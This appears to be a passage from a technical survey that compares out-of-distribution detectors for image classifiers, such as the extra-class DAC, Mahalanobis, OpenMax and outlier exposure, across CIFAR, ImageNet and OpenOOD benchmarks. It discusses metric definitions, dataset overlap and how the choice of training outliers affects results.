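The DAC also had the advantage of training on outliers. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined such training with the Mahalanobis detector, using a ResNet-34 and outliers from Tiny Images, so their results are more comparable to the DAC's.

Their training method, OECC, is a variant of OE with the loss

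$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max_k p_k(x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{outliers}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - p_k(x)\Big|$$

where A is the network's accuracy on the training data. The middle term keeps the average confidence on familiar images close to that accuracy, which discourages overconfidence. The last term pulls predictions on outliers towards uniform ones, as OE does, but measures the gap differently. With four classes and an outlier that gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the inner sum is 0.45 + 3 × 0.15, or 0.9.

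Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the network in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with this loss, for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. They then computed the class means and covariance matrices from the new features and applied the full Mahalanobis detector, including its change to the input and its use of several layers.

On CIFAR-100, the combination had an AUROC of 98.7% on SVHN, 12 points higher than the DAC, 98.3% on Tiny ImageNet, one point higher, and 98.6% on LSUN, less than 0.2 points higher. On CIFAR-10, it had 99.2%, 99.6% and 99.8% on the same three datasets, slightly below the DAC each time.

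Both detectors get outliers in this pairing, but the tuning problem returns. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the Mahalanobis settings and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ using validation data that included OOD images, as Lee and colleagues did for their more favourable results.

The training outliers added little to a detector tuned in this way. Across the six CIFAR tests, OECC raised its AUROC by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The gain was clearer when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. With CIFAR-100, the share of LSUN images detected at that threshold rose from 90.9% to 95.6%. AUROC was already above 98% without OECC, so these results are a poor guide to how much the same outliers would improve a Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images. Thulasidasan and colleagues used that detector in their comparison, and it had far more room to improve.

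### Two meanings of FPR95

The FPR95 values copied for the Mahalanobis detector probably measure something different from the DAC's. Lee and colleagues treat in-distribution examples as positive and report the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate, which was 75.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with adversarial tuning. The DAC paper lists the corresponding FPR95 as 24.2%, which is 100% minus 75.8%, and the same subtraction reproduces the other five Mahalanobis values.

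The 24.2% is therefore the share of house numbers that the detector accepted. Thulasidasan and colleagues say they treat OOD as the positive class in their own measurements, so the DAC's 1.89% should be the share of CIFAR-10 images that it flagged as OOD when it caught 95% of house numbers. They write that the papers they compare with also treat OOD as positive, but this is not true of Lee and colleagues' paper.

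The code that Thulasidasan and colleagues released, in a repository called Abstention-OoD, would settle how they computed the DAC's values. Even without it, AUROC limits how much the definition can matter, since it is the same whichever class is positive. Suppose that a detector misses a share m of OOD images at the threshold that flags 5% of ID images. For the first 5% of the horizontal axis, its ROC curve then cannot rise above 1 − m, so it loses an area of at least 0.05 × m. Exchanging the two classes gives the same limit, so under either definition

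$$\text{FPR95} \le \frac{1 - \text{AUROC}}{0.05}$$

Applied to the DAC's AUROCs, this gives the highest FPR95 that it could have under either definition:

| Known classes | OOD images | Highest possible FPR95, DAC | Copied FPR95, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 100% | 58.1% |
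| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 57.2% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 31.0% | 43.4% |

In four of the six tests, the DAC's FPR95 is better than the copied value under either definition, though only slightly for CIFAR-10 against LSUN. In the other two, CIFAR-100 against SVHN and against Tiny ImageNet, the limit is too loose to show whether the DAC is better, and its reported leads of 17 and 18 points could shrink or disappear if both detectors used the same definition.

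The mismatch also affects the ranking of the Mahalanobis detector and OpenMax. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, they have nearly the same FPR95, 24.2% and 23.7%, although the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC is almost five points higher. AUROC is the safer measure for comparisons that include copied figures.

### CIFAR pictures among the outliers

Both CIFAR sets come from Tiny Images, which Thulasidasan and colleagues also sampled for their outliers. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they do not mention removing CIFAR pictures from that sample. They call the outliers "uncurated" and say only that these are known to be mostly disjoint from the training set.

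The number of exact duplicates is probably small. The 100,000 outliers are about one in 800 of the collection's 80 million images, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. If the outliers were chosen at random, about 75 of them (less than 0.1%) are CIFAR-10 images, including 12 or 13 from the test set.

Other pictures of the known classes are likely to be more common. Many of the 75,000 or so nouns behind Tiny Images name kinds of dog, bird, ship or truck. Each such picture among the outliers trains the DAC to put a familiar object in the extra class. This kind of overlap should make the DAC worse at accepting familiar images, so it probably did not inflate the DAC's results.

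A second overlap could have helped the DAC. A collection that covers so many nouns very probably contains classrooms, bedrooms and many of the objects in Tiny ImageNet. If so, the DAC was trained on pictures of the same things as the test images, labelled "outlier". The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does not allow this overlap.

The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. The DAC's AUROC was above 97% on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN but only 86.9% on SVHN, which consists of close-ups of house numbers. Such images are presumably rare in a collection built from nouns. They also look very different from CIFAR photographs, so a detector that had learned to recognize unfamiliar images in general should detect them easily. However, the AUROC was lower on Places365 (92.7%) than on LSUN, though both show scenes, which suggests that shared categories are not the whole explanation.

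Researchers can no longer repeat the experiment with a fresh sample of Tiny Images, because its makers withdrew the collection in 2020 over its offensive content. In 2022, Bitterwolf and colleagues wrote that no good substitute for Tiny Images had yet become established for use with CIFAR classifiers. Some later work, including *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), uses 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images that Hendrycks and colleagues had cleaned. This set allows researchers to train different methods on the same outliers.

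### Resized test images

Zhang and colleagues exclude older resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because of visible artifacts. Shrinking an image by dropping pixels without smoothing it first leaves jagged edges that ordinary CIFAR pictures don't have, and a detector can respond to those edges instead of the unfamiliar object.

Lee and colleagues took both datasets from the public code repository for ODIN. A description of that repository on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists separate cropped and resized versions of Tiny ImageNet. Lee and colleagues say they shrank the images to 32 × 32, which suggests they used the resized versions. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed the same set-up and based part of their experiments on the same code.

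Thulasidasan and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet pictures themselves. They don't say how they prepared the LSUN pictures or which resizing method they used.

The maximum-softmax baseline offers a rough check on whether the two groups used equivalent images, because both ran it on a ResNet-34. These are its AUROCs in percent:

| Known classes | OOD images | Lee and colleagues | Thulasidasan and colleagues |
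|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 77.2 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8 | 87.9 |

With CIFAR-100, the baseline results were similar on SVHN, which needs no resizing, but Thulasidasan and colleagues' were 9 points higher on Tiny ImageNet and 12 points higher on LSUN. These gaps are far larger than the variation between their runs, which was about one point or less. Different image files are the more likely cause, given the agreement on SVHN, though differences in training could also be responsible.

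It is hard to say which detector this favoured. The images that Thulasidasan and colleagues used were easier for softmax, which may account for some of the DAC's large leads on the same two tests. But the Mahalanobis detector also uses early layers, which respond to edges and other simple properties. Jagged edges in the older files could have helped it, especially when Lee and colleagues tuned its layer weights on images from the same files. This may partly explain why it scored 98.2% on LSUN in a test where softmax scored only 75.8%.

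SVHN is the cleanest of the three tests because it avoids the resizing problem. With CIFAR-10, the DAC did best on SVHN under both kinds of tuning, leading by 4 points with one and 0.4 with the other. With CIFAR-100, its lead was small and uncertain with adversarial tuning, and it fell behind with tuning on OOD images.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Thulasidasan and colleagues do not report how accurately the DAC classifies CIFAR images, and a loss of accuracy would not show up in AUROC or FPR95. The Mahalanobis detector is added to an already trained classifier, so it leaves the predictions unchanged. The ResNet that Lee and colleagues used was 93.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 78.3% on CIFAR-100.

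Training on outliers can reduce accuracy. When Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned a Wide ResNet with OECC, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 73.1% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell further, to 92.7% and 71.3%, without the term that controls confidence. In *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, OE had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy but lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 77.0% to 75.0%.

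Other experiments with an extra class found either a clear improvement or a change of about a point in either direction, so a large loss for the DAC is unlikely. But a loss of one or two points on CIFAR-100 would matter to someone choosing between the detectors, because on that dataset the DAC beat the Mahalanobis detector on house numbers by only 2.5 points of AUROC.

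## Do the rankings hold on other benchmarks?

In the 2021 comparison, the DAC came first in every test, and the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than OpenMax in five of six. Later benchmarks support the DAC's result better than the Mahalanobis detector's lead over OpenMax. Training on outliers still works very well for CIFAR classifiers, especially on near-OOD images, but OpenMax usually beats the plain Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet and loses to it on a Vision Transformer.

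### How OpenOOD v1.5 tests detectors

Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than a hundred papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern. OpenOOD v1.5 fixes the datasets, networks and tuning rules so that readers can compare results from different papers. Its four sets of known classes include ImageNet-1K, the full thousand-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset that needs less computing power.

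| Known classes | Near-OOD test images | Far-OOD test images | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
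| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

Zhang and colleagues built TIN-597 by taking the 800 ImageNet classes not in Tiny ImageNet and removing 203 related to CIFAR classes. ImageNet-800 consists of the 800 classes outside ImageNet-200. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find, and no method that trains on outliers had yet succeeded there. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger version of ImageNet.

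Zhang and colleagues use the validation outliers to choose a detector's settings. They try several values, keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images, and only then run the test. This prevents the kind of tuning Lee and colleagues did on images from the test datasets. The validation images are not completely separate from the test images, because they come from the same collection as one of the test sets, although they show different categories.

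For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18 three times for each method and report the average, whereas the first version of OpenOOD used a single run. For ImageNet-1K, most detectors use one publicly available ResNet-50.

### OpenMax overtakes the Mahalanobis detector

The table gives near-OOD AUROC followed by far-OOD AUROC, in percent. A dash marks a missing value.

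| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| OpenMax | 87.62 / 89.62 | 76.41 / 79.48 | 80.27 / 90.20 | 74.77 / 89.26 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 60.43 / 73.90 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 54.32 / 69.27 | 49.67 / 67.52 |
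| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| MOS | 71.45 / 76.41 | 80.40 / – | 69.84 / 80.46 | 72.85 / 82.75 |
| OE | 94.82 / 96.00 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 84.84 / 89.02 | – |

OpenMax beats the plain Mahalanobis detector in seven of the eight comparisons. The two almost tie in the eighth, which uses far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. On near-OOD images, OpenMax leads by about 18 points for CIFAR-100 and 19 for ImageNet-1K. For CIFAR-10 it leads by only about three points, and the Mahalanobis result varies by 2.4 points between runs.

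On near-OOD images, both detectors score below maximum softmax in all four benchmarks, OpenMax by up to 4 points and the Mahalanobis detector by up to 22. On far-OOD images, the plain Mahalanobis detector still scores below maximum softmax, but OpenMax scores 4 points above it on ImageNet-1K and almost 2 points above it on CIFAR-100. This OpenMax result fits Bendale and Boult's finding that OpenMax rejected meaningless patterns more reliably than photographs of unseen classes.

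The relative Mahalanobis distance recovers most of the loss, raising near-OOD AUROC by more than 20 points on three of the four benchmarks and bringing the detector roughly level with maximum softmax. A ranking that lists only "Mahalanobis" can therefore mislead, because the choice of Mahalanobis version matters more than the choice between OpenMax and softmax.

### Why the Mahalanobis results fell

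*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenOOD results for each dataset separately. SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, is the best point of comparison with the 2021 paper because both tests use it and its images need no resizing. The values are AUROCs on SVHN, in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 2021 comparison | CIFAR-10, OpenOOD | CIFAR-100, 2021 comparison | CIFAR-100, OpenOOD |
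|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 90.7 | 89.8 | 80.9 | 82.1 |
| Mahalanobis, full detector | 95.5 | – | 84.4 | – |
| Mahalanobis, plain | – | 91.2 | – | 70.7 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | – | 66.6 | – | 53.8 |

The OpenMax results agree to within about one point, although the two groups used different networks and code. But the Mahalanobis version with several layers does far worse than the full 2018 detector, even though it is the version closest to it. The networks differ here too, but the size of the drop suggests that the detector's success depended heavily on its tuning.

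This version still works on one dataset, MNIST's handwritten digits, where its AUROC is 99.2% for the CIFAR-10 network and 98.2% for the CIFAR-100 network. On Places365, the figures are 52.5% and 42.3%. For the CIFAR-100 network, it scores 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Both are below 50%, so it tends to rate these unfamiliar images as more familiar than CIFAR-100 test images. Reversing the score would help a little on these datasets but would make it rate MNIST digits as the most familiar images.

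Early layers respond to simple image properties, which probably explains the pattern. White digits on a black background differ from CIFAR photographs in almost all of these properties, while photographs of other objects share most of them.

Yahiaoui and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their detector, bounding box anomaly scoring (BBAS). BBAS divides the training images of each class into clusters and defines a box for each cluster from the lowest and highest values of each monitored activation. One version of the score counts how many of a new image's activations fall outside the best-fitting box. For CIFAR-100, monitoring three blocks of convolutional layers in addition to the final features raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%.

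### Where an extra class would rank

Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a plain extra class trained on real outliers, so their results do not directly show whether the DAC would still rank first. The closest substitute is OE, which learns from the same kind of outliers. OE has the highest near-OOD AUROC in the table on all three benchmarks that provide training outliers, leading by five points on CIFAR-10 and eight on CIFAR-100.

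OE's advantage is smaller or absent on far-OOD images. Relative Mahalanobis beats OE by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, and OpenMax and maximum softmax each beat OE by about a point on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, reaches 96.7% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 without training on outliers, slightly more than OE. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers.

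Wan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing OCL, an extra-class detector, on the same benchmark. Their OE results are within a point of Zhang and colleagues'. OCL beats the plain Mahalanobis detector by 7 to 30 points and the relative version by 1 to 9. It beats OpenMax by 4 to 13 points in five of six comparisons and trails it by less than half a point in the sixth, on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200. Although these figures come from two papers, the DAC's first place in 2021 was evidently not due only to its test images.

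An extra output is not enough to make a good detector. MOS, whose "others" classes need no outside images, performs worse than maximum softmax on CIFAR-10 and on both ImageNet benchmarks. It also classifies ImageNet-1K less accurately than the ordinary network (72.8% versus 76.2%).

MOS does better in what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection. This test adds unusual images of known classes to the ID test set, including blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs and pictures in other styles, such as drawings. Detectors should accept these images, but most detectors' near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K drops by more than ten points when they are added. Maximum softmax falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, while MOS falls from 72.9% to 66.2%, the smallest drop of any method. MOS therefore scores below maximum softmax on the standard test but above it when these images count as ID.

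### Background images on ImageNet and Places

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) compared six detectors on larger datasets. They trained one ResNet-18 on 500 of ImageNet's thousand classes and another on 217 of the 434 scene classes in Places. The OOD images came either from the other dataset or from the remaining classes of the same one. Each test used 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images. They tuned the detectors on Gaussian noise to avoid favouring any test set.

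They also trained networks with background images, taken from Places for the ImageNet network and from ImageNet for the Places network. They call this background class regularisation, but the network has no extra output. It learns to give background images uniform predictions and short feature vectors, so the method is closer to OE than to the DAC. The table shows AUROC in percent for four of the six detectors, averaged over five runs.

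| Training | Score | ImageNet against Places | ImageNet against unseen ImageNet classes | Places against ImageNet | Places against unseen Places classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Maximum softmax | 82.3 | 78.5 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| Ordinary | ODIN | 90.6 | 85.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary | OpenMax | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 59.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
| With background images | Maximum softmax | 91.0 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
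| With background images | ODIN | 95.7 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 64.3 |
| With background images | OpenMax | 83.7 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| With background images | Mahalanobis | 40.3 | 60.8 | 48.5 | 66.0 |

With ordinary training, OpenMax beats the Mahalanobis detector in both ImageNet tests. On Places, OpenMax is ten points ahead on images from ImageNet, but the Mahalanobis detector is nine points ahead on unseen scenes. Their ranking can therefore change even with the same type of network.

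Background images raise the AUROC of maximum softmax by 9 and 26 points when the OOD images come from the other dataset. These gains overstate the benefit because the background images come from that dataset too. When the OOD images show unseen classes from the same dataset as the known classes, the gain is only about one point. Roady and colleagues conclude that background images can help if suitable ones exist but are impractical for large datasets, where almost any picture may show a known class.

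The Mahalanobis detector performs worse with background training in all four tests, and below chance in two. A possible reason is that this training deliberately shortens the feature vectors of background images, and Müller and Hein later linked short feature vectors to small distances. The detector may therefore score similar OOD images as in-distribution. If so, training on outliers does not automatically help every score, and a fair comparison would have to pair each detector with a suitable training method.

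### An extra class for plant diseases

The plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* does include an extra class. Its ID data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which a ResNet-18 sorts into healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers are 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, images that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence. The OOD test images show cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC in percent and the average accuracy across the five leaf classes.

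| Method | Training outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 94.2 |
| OE | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Extra class | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

Energy fine-tuning trains the network to separate familiar images from outliers by their free-energy scores. The extra class does better, with almost no errors and the highest accuracy on leaves. At the 95% threshold, its false positive rate on flowers is 0.1%, compared with 21.2% for energy fine-tuning and 84.7% for OE.

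*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* leaves the extra class out of its ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it learns from labelled outliers. That reason does not justify the exclusion, since OE and energy fine-tuning learn from the same 1,600 pictures and also need the outliers to be labelled.

The training differs in other ways, however. The extra-class model has a separate yes-or-no loss for each output, and this change alone raised AUROC on flowers by 38 points in a model trained without outliers. The extra-class model also started from general ImageNet weights, whereas OE fine-tuned a trained plant classifier with a much lower learning rate. The results do not show how much of the lead came from the extra output.

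The task may also have been easy, because all the familiar images show apple leaves. A network only has to learn what a leaf looks like to reject cars and textures. Leaves with an unfamiliar disease would be a harder test, but the study did not include any.

The study also leaves out OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector. A related measurement suggests that a distance-based detector would have been a stronger baseline than softmax. For the ordinary network, trained without outliers, the cosine distance from an image's features to those of its five nearest training images had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. The softmax score's AUROC on the same task is 58% in the study's text but 41.5% in its table, so it is unclear how weak that baseline is.

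### How the network changes the winner

Besides the public ResNet-50, OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark includes two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Yahiaoui and colleagues list results for all three networks, and the table shows near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC in percent. ASH changes the activations in a late layer before the network computes its logits. The BBAS version here combines the boxes of several classes according to their softmax probabilities.

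| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| OpenMax | 74.8 / 89.3 | 73.6 / 89.3 | 76.6 / 88.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4 / 74.3 | 79.0 / 92.6 | 75.2 / 91.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 86.4 | 80.1 / 92.6 | 78.3 / 92.3 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |
| BBAS | 78.6 / 95.1 | 82.3 / 92.0 | 83.0 / 93.0 |

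OpenMax's performance hardly changes from one network to another, while the Mahalanobis detector gains almost 24 points on near-OOD images when ViT-B/16 replaces the ResNet. With ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis detector beats OpenMax by about five points on near-OOD images and three on far-OOD images. With Swin-T, OpenMax is slightly ahead on near-OOD images and the Mahalanobis detector on far-OOD images. ASH is among the best detectors on the ResNet but close to or below chance on both transformers.

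The transformers classify ImageNet images more accurately than the ResNet (about 81% compared with 76%), but this does not explain the change. Maximum softmax improves by only about a point on far-OOD images and gets worse on near-OOD images with ViT-B/16. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most detectors suit convolutional networks such as ResNets because researchers developed them on such networks. For the Mahalanobis detector, Müller and Hein point instead to how much feature vector lengths vary within a network.

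The network's training data also matters. Zhang and colleagues added a linear classifier to the features of DINOv2, which learns from a large collection of unlabelled images. Two simple scores, maximum softmax and the largest logit, detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better with DINOv2 than with a ViT of the same size trained only on ImageNet. With CLIP, the improvement was clear only on far-OOD images.

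### Standings in 2026

Researchers still use OpenOOD v1.5. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a paper from November, lists ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T as its three standard ImageNet networks. The best detectors for already-trained networks have improved considerably since the benchmark appeared. The next table shows the highest AUROC in each column of Yahiaoui and colleagues' comparison alongside OE's result, in percent. GEN is an entropy score computed from the softmax probabilities.

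| Known classes | OOD group | OE | Best detector without outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 94.8 | 90.8 (BBAS) |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 96.0 | 95.2 (BBAS) |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 88.3 | 81.3 (GEN) |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 81.4 | 88.7 (BBAS) |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 84.8 | 84.8 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 89.0 | 95.1 (BBAS) |

Training on outliers (OE) keeps a clear lead on near-OOD images for the two CIFAR sets, but it is now six or seven points behind on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the extra class is also behind on far-OOD images for those two datasets, by about five points on each. The BBAS figures slightly favour BBAS because they come from whichever of its four versions did best.

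Mahalanobis-type detectors are again among the best detectors on ImageNet. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a diversity-based detector has the best average over OpenOOD's three ImageNet networks, and the relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features comes second. The paper notes that other detectors may do better on a single network.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which takes its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set, compares 21 detectors on eight networks. On every network, a Mahalanobis-type score is the best or within 2.3 points of the best, while detectors that reshape activations or weights are the weakest group. This is almost the reverse of the order on OpenOOD with a ResNet-50, where SCALE and ASH do very well. The new benchmark is also much harder. No combination of detector and network has an FPR95 below 64.4%, and one network that averages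 21.2% on other datasets has 65.0% here.

The ranking changes again in *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark with 3.1 million images. Gram is one of the three best detectors there but among the worst on OpenOOD, where its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 is 58.7%. Newer networks do not consistently beat a ResNet on ICONIC-444.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares outlier exposure (OE) directly with Mahalanobis++, a modern Mahalanobis detector. OE has the higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 (97.5% against 95.9%), but Mahalanobis++ has the higher AUROC on ImageNet-1K (88.1% against 81.6%). Fine-tuning with OE raised the ImageNet network's accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%, so poor classification does not explain OE's lower AUROC there. The CIFAR-10 figures are less reliable because the test includes the resized LSUN images that Zhang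 and colleagues exclude.

Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, uses outliers in a different way. It fine-tunes the network while learning two low-dimensional subspaces of its features, one for familiar images and one for outliers. The score is the difference between two reconstruction errors:

$$S(x) = E_{\text{outlier}}(x) - E_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

RecOE gives an image a high score when the image fits the ID subspace well and the outlier subspace poorly, as a familiar image should. Like an extra class, it represents outliers separately instead of only training for uniform predictions on them. On ImageNet-1K, RecOE has an AUROC of 88.5% on near-OOD images, seven points more than Mahalanobis++, and 93.6% on far-OOD images, about one point less. RecOE does not always outperform OE. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as training outliers, OE has the higher AUROC (85.8% compared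 with 80.8%), while RecOE has the lower FPR95.

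## How does the choice of training outliers affect the result?

A network trained on outliers learns whatever most easily separates them from the known classes, which may not be the objects in the images. If the images of known classes are sharp and the outliers are slightly blurred, the network can reduce its loss just by detecting blur. It will then accept a sharp picture of an unfamiliar animal as a known class.

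In tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the extra class detected near-OOD images much better when the training outliers came from Tiny Images than when they came from OpenImages.

### When the network learns image style

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that outliers from a separate dataset make detectors overfit to low-level differences between datasets. Outliers from the web make this worse because they often include known classes. If trucks appear in both the known-class images and the outliers, the detector can only tell the two groups of trucks apart by the style of the pictures.

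Peng and colleagues start with unlabelled images, some of known classes and some not, and sort them again in every training epoch. Their method gives each image a free-energy score, which is high when the logits for the known classes are high, and compares it with two thresholds taken from the scores of labelled images. Images above the upper threshold join the training data for their most probable class, and images below the lower one serve as outliers. The method leaves out the rest. Earlier methods sorted every image into one of the two groups and so made more mistakes. Peng and colleagues report better detection than these methods on two benchmarks. However, the sorting relies on the network's own scores, so a known object in a very unusual style could still end up among the outliers.

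Detectors can also come to depend on image style when they are trained without outliers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP-based detectors on two sets of images from familiar ImageNet classes, one of new photographs and one of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Performance differed more between the two sets for detectors trained on a few ImageNet examples than for those without such training.

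### Three measures of an outlier set

Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, asked which outliers best protect a classifier with an extra class. Training one network per candidate set and testing each on many kinds of OOD images takes a lot of computation, so they proposed three measures that need only an ordinary classifier trained on the known classes. They reasoned that good outliers closely surround every known class in feature space, so that the extra class covers the space beyond them. Work on generated outliers has the same aim.

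Softmax-based entropy (SE) measures how evenly the outliers spread over the known classes. If the ordinary classifier assigns a share q_k of the outliers to class k, then

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log q_k$$

With ten classes, SE is 2.30 if each class gets a tenth of the outliers and 0 if one class gets them all.

Coverage ratio (CR) is the share of familiar images that have an outlier nearby. For each outlier, the method finds the k familiar images with the most similar features. CR counts the familiar images that appear on at least one of these lists:

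$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{number of ID images on at least one list}}{\text{number of ID images}}$$

Suppose there are ten familiar images and two outliers, with k = 4. CR is 40% if both outliers have the same four neighbours and 80% if they have no neighbour in common.

Coverage distance (CD) is the average distance between the outliers and the familiar images on their lists. For M outliers o_j with features f(o_j),

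$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{list of } o_j} \lVert f(x_i) - f(o_j)\rVert_2$$

A good set has high SE and high CR. If two sets are equal on both, Abbasi and colleagues prefer the one with the lower CD. They used k = 4 and 10,000 images from each set. These are the values for a CIFAR-10 classifier, where iSUN is another set of scene photographs:

| Candidate outliers | SE | CR | CD |
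|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 21.4% | 2.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.91 | 16.5% | 2.68 |
| iSUN | 1.77 | 13.3% | 2.68 |
| LSUN | 2.04 | 12.9% | 2.95 |
| SVHN | 1.54 | 9.0% | 2.39 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.26 | 1.9% | 2.23 |
| CIFAR-10 test images, for comparison | 2.30 | 81.0% | 1.03 |

CIFAR-100 is the best candidate on SE and CR. Gaussian noise has the lowest CD but is the worst on SE and CR, because the classifier assigns most of the noise to a single class. The measures sometimes rank candidates differently. LSUN, for example, has a higher SE than Tiny ImageNet but a lower CR, and there is no rule for weighing one measure against another.

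The researchers then trained extra-class networks on each set. A network rejected an image when the extra class had the highest probability.

| Training outliers | Known images labelled correctly | Known images rejected | Known images mislabelled | OOD images rejected, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | – | 12.0% | – |
| SVHN (poor) | 87.8% | 0.03% | 12.2% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (good) | 85.4% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 85.1% |

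The two outlier sets gave very different results, but the networks also had different false-alarm rates. The network trained on SVHN rejected almost no familiar images, so a lower threshold would have caught more OOD images. However, Lee and colleagues had compared detectors at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate, and their extra class trained on SVHN still caught no other kind of OOD image.

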